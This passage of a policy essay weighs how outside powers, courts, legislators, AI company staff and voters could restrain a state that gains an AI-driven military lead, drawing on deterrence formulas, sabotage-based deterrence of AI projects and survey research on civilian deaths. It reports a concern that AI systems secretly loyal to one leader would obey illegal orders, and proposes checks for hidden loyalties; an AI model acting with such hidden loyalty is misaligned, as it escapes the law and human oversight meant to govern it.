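Energy exporters would have less leverage over American or Chinese data centres. The United States is the world's largest producer of oil and gas, and China, though it imports most of its oil, generates most of its electricity from its own coal, hydro, wind and solar power. Exporters of electrical equipment may have more leverage than exporters of fuel, because the United States imports most of its large power transformers and buyers can wait years for one. But transformers are much easier to copy than EUV machines.

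### Rivals with nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military lead. A state with *subnuclear dominance* could subdue others with cyberweapons or drones but could not prevent nuclear retaliation. A state with a *strategic monopoly* could also prevent nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain how the first could turn into the second. A nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize exceeds

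V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's weapons before the rival can use them, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the cost of the strike itself. With invented values of I = 10 and D = 1,000:

- at π = 0.5, the prize must exceed 1,020
- at π = 0.9, it must exceed about 122
- at π = 0.99, it must exceed about 20.

Deterrence could therefore weaken very quickly once a state can find nearly all of its rival's weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that even a false belief that a state has this ability could undermine deterrence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that constant innovation could probably still preserve the ability to retaliate, but concedes that modifying strategic weapons takes a very long time and that the effort could start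 an arms race.

A rival that is falling behind could also automate its response. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A deterrent preserved this way puts everyone at risk of an accidental launch, including the outsiders it might help.

Deterrence isn't accountability by Grant and Keohane's definition. A nuclear-armed state threatens retaliation for an attack on itself, whether or not the attack breaks a standard that others accept. The threat also protects few other people, since nobody would believe that China might risk a nuclear war over 80 people killed at a port in Yemen. Deterrence helps outsiders indirectly, because as long as one state cannot disarm another, it cannot control all of the world's factories, courts and newspapers.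 The rival government may treat journalists no better, though.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a threat that comes closer to accountability. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, states would deter one another from seeking a monopoly by threatening to sabotage AI projects, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles if necessary. They argue that this threat would give states leverage to demand inspections. If governments agreed on which projects were acceptable and sabotaged only those that inspectors found in breach, the arrangement would have a standard, information and a sanction.

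It would protect governments from one another, however, and its rules would not forbid bombing a port. It also has to work before a state gets far ahead. A state that already had a strategic monopoly could presumably protect its data centres or punish anyone who attacked them.

### Middle powers acting together

Countries such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and the Netherlands cannot match the United States or China across the whole of AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that together they have enough money, technology and industry to keep some bargaining power. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* describes four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and using AI from several countries.

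The strategy a country chooses matters to outsiders. A country that aligns with the AI-superior state gets protection but expects heavy retaliation if it criticises that state. A country that specialises has something to withhold from that state, and countries that share sovereignty can more easily withhold it together.

A coalition is useful mainly because it spreads the retaliation. Several links in the chip supply chain can each stop production alone, so a coalition does not need to include all of them. If a country that refuses alone faces retaliation of 60 and other costs of 15, its total of 75 exceeds its reasons for refusing, which are 50, and it stays out. If three other countries agree to share the retaliation equally, each of the four bears 15, and the refusing country's total costs fall to 30. It then refuses, as long as it expects the refusal to prevent the harm.

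The state would try to break up such a group by offering one member a separate deal. The partners would have to promise compensation before any of them knows who will need it. In 2023 the European Union adopted an *anti-coercion instrument*, a law that lets it respond jointly when a foreign government puts economic pressure on a member. The law is designed to defend members, and it is unclear whether they would use it to protect one that had spoken up for Yemenis.

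Some middle powers also host data centres. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war. A host government could cut the power to such a site without using force, but it may depend on the state it would be acting against for its air defences. An AI-superior state would also probably keep its most important computers at home.

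### What open models give NGOs, journalists and courts

An investigator can compare a wall with a satellite image or sort thousands of documents without the world's best model, and one several months behind may be good enough. Once she has downloaded such a model, its maker cannot cut her off, which matters because American sanctions can end a judge's accounts with American companies. She still needs computers and electricity, and the state may withhold the satellite images.

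She is worse off in a direct contest with the state. A slightly older model may fail to block the newest hacking tool or detect the newest kind of fake. If the state's private models are years ahead of anything she can download, sources may stop trusting her with their names.

Open models therefore mainly raise d, the chance of establishing what happened, and do little to raise p, the chance that someone punishes the state. The same is true of a foreign court's use of AI to assess evidence faster. The Schrems rulings worked because American companies wanted European data. A court would keep that kind of leverage as long as the state's companies wanted foreign customers, but a company that earned almost everything at home could close its European offices instead of complying.

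### Courts and legislators at home

A state's own courts have leverage because its officials and companies generally obey them. Courts have sometimes used this leverage on behalf of foreigners. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that foreigners imprisoned at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts. Congress took away this right in 2005 and 2006. In 2008 the Court ruled by five votes to four, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, that the Constitution guaranteed it, and federal judges then ordered the release of some of the prisoners.

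The protection was narrow. In 2010 an appeals court refused to extend it to foreigners whom the United States had captured elsewhere and held at Bagram, its air base in Afghanistan. Nor does it help the relatives of someone killed by a missile, who have no detention to challenge. Still, an American judge's order freed prisoners from an American base, which no foreign court has done.

Legislators can also demand records, set conditions on spending and remove officials. Their main weakness so far is that they rarely use these powers on behalf of foreigners. AI could help them do so. If the law gave a senator's office access to every strike assessment, staff could use a good model to read them all instead of waiting for the Pentagon's summary.

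Both institutions depend on people who carry out their decisions. If a president tells soldiers to ignore a judge, some of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that AI systems loyal to one leader would not refuse. They recommend that developers build models to obey the law, check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the best systems. It would matter a great deal to outsiders whether "the law" included the protections that the laws of war give foreign civilians, or only citizens' rights.

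### The people who build the models

Staff at AI companies may be at their most powerful now. They know how the models work, and a company that lost a few hundred of its best researchers would quickly fall behind. As AI does more of the research, v falls because each person who leaves takes less with them, and t falls because the company can replace their work sooner. A walkout that would delay a project by six months today might eventually delay it by a day.

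Employees' knowledge may give them leverage for longer than their labour does. Even a highly automated company would have some people who knew what it had built and for whom, and one person's leak can reveal more than mass resignations would. Strong legal protection for whistleblowers would therefore remain useful after strikes had stopped working. Staff who want contractual limits on military use should ask for them while staff are still hard to replace, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a government may act against a company that agrees to such limits.

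### Would voters accept foreign deaths?

In free elections, voters can dismiss a government however little it needs their labour. The best-known evidence on whether they would do so for outsiders is an experiment by the political scientists Sagan and Valentino, reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 of its soldiers, or launch a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians.

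*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56% of respondents chose the nuclear attack. In another group, 67% preferred a conventional attack that would kill as many civilians to the invasion. In a third version, a nuclear attack would kill 2 million civilians, or 100 for each soldier, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it.

Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that 84% of supporters of the attack thought Iran's leaders were morally responsible for the civilian deaths. Almost 70% also thought the civilians bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government, even though the civilians could not control it.

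Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons in a war. Critics think they misread the public. Washington Monthly points out that the story in their Iran study mentioned no advice from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers, and that experts would probably speak out because such an attack would break international law. A researcher who repeated the study argues in *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) that Sagan and Valentino drew the wrong conclusion. In a 2020 replication, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that most Americans consider it wrong to target civilians, and that people were less willing to support the bombing when first asked to think about law or ethics.

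Later surveys by Sagan and Valentino's team mostly supported the original finding. A 2019 study about North Korea again found limited aversion to killing enemy civilians, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*. In 2022, Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill reported surveys from the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found considerable support for such attacks in all four.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because many people accept the rule against killing civilians but set it aside when their own soldiers are at risk and nobody reminds them of the rule. If so, voters alone are a poor safeguard, but a better one when generals, lawyers or journalists remind them, which gives a government another reason to keep such people quiet.

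The experiment may be less informative about wars fought mainly by machines, because its respondents had to choose between foreign civilians and American soldiers. An AI-superior state could often protect civilians by spending more money or taking more time, and voters might agree to that more readily. But a war that kills no Americans may get so little attention that nobody asks voters. As far as I can forecast from surveys like these about imaginary wars, that inattention seems at least as likely as voters being more willing to protect civilians.

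### Promises made before the lead is secure

Most surrogates would lose leverage as one state pulled ahead, so they might do better to get commitments before that happens. States that do not yet know which of them will lead have a reason to agree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that limits on the leader would leave it 60 units worse off and the other state 100 units better off. If each has an even chance of leading, each expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 units by signing. A state that puts its own chance of leading above 62.5% would refuse.

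The promise is harder to keep than to make, because once one state knows that it leads, it loses 60 under the limits and gains nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force, and by definition few others could threaten an AI-superior state.

The United States has left two treaties that have been used as models, without much harm to itself. Both treaties allowed withdrawal. The first, agreed with the Soviet Union in 1972, limited both countries' missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The United States left it in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was much weaker. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, after accusing Russia of violations.

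**Shared control of compute** would give other governments something to withhold. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches for AI projects. One version would be chips that run only while several governments keep renewing a digital licence. Suppose the state loses 20 for each month without the chips. If it needs 12 months to remove the lock or build chips without one, it loses 240 by breaking the agreement, which is more than a gain of 100. If it can remove the lock in a month, it loses only 20. The state would physically hold most of the chips and have the best hackers, so one month is a serious possibility. Keeping some of the data centres in other countries would help. A government might also use its off-switch in an unrelated quarrel, which would weaken the state's reason to behave well.

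**Inspection rights** would mainly provide a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a project and report only whether it complied, which would let a state accept inspection without revealing its secrets. Such a report is very useful while other states can still respond to it. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later, so other states had a warning but did not prevent the test. Inspections of AI projects would also not reveal what the state did to people in Hodeida unless the agreement covered the military's use of AI as well as AI development.

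**Legal standing for foreigners** would let foreigners harmed by the state sue it in its own courts. It is the most promising of the three against a state that no foreign power can threaten, because it doesn't depend on foreign enforcement. A law could let relatives of people killed in its strikes abroad demand the strike records and compensation, and waive the state's immunity for such claims. After some years, judges would have precedents to follow, lawyers would have clients, and officers would be used to keeping records for a court.

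A legislature can still repeal a law, as Belgium did in 2003. Congress tried to take away the Guantánamo prisoners' right, but they kept it because it rested on the Constitution. A new constitutional protection would need an amendment, which in the United States takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and voters who accept foreign deaths in surveys are unlikely to demand one. An ordinary law would be much easier to pass, but also much easier to repeal.

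Outside governments could press for such a law while the state still needs them. Fully replacing the makers of chips and chip-making tools may take about a decade, or less if AI speeds up the work. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together ask for legal standing for foreigners in return for long-term supply. That would use up leverage they would rather keep for their own security, and none of them appears to have made such a request.
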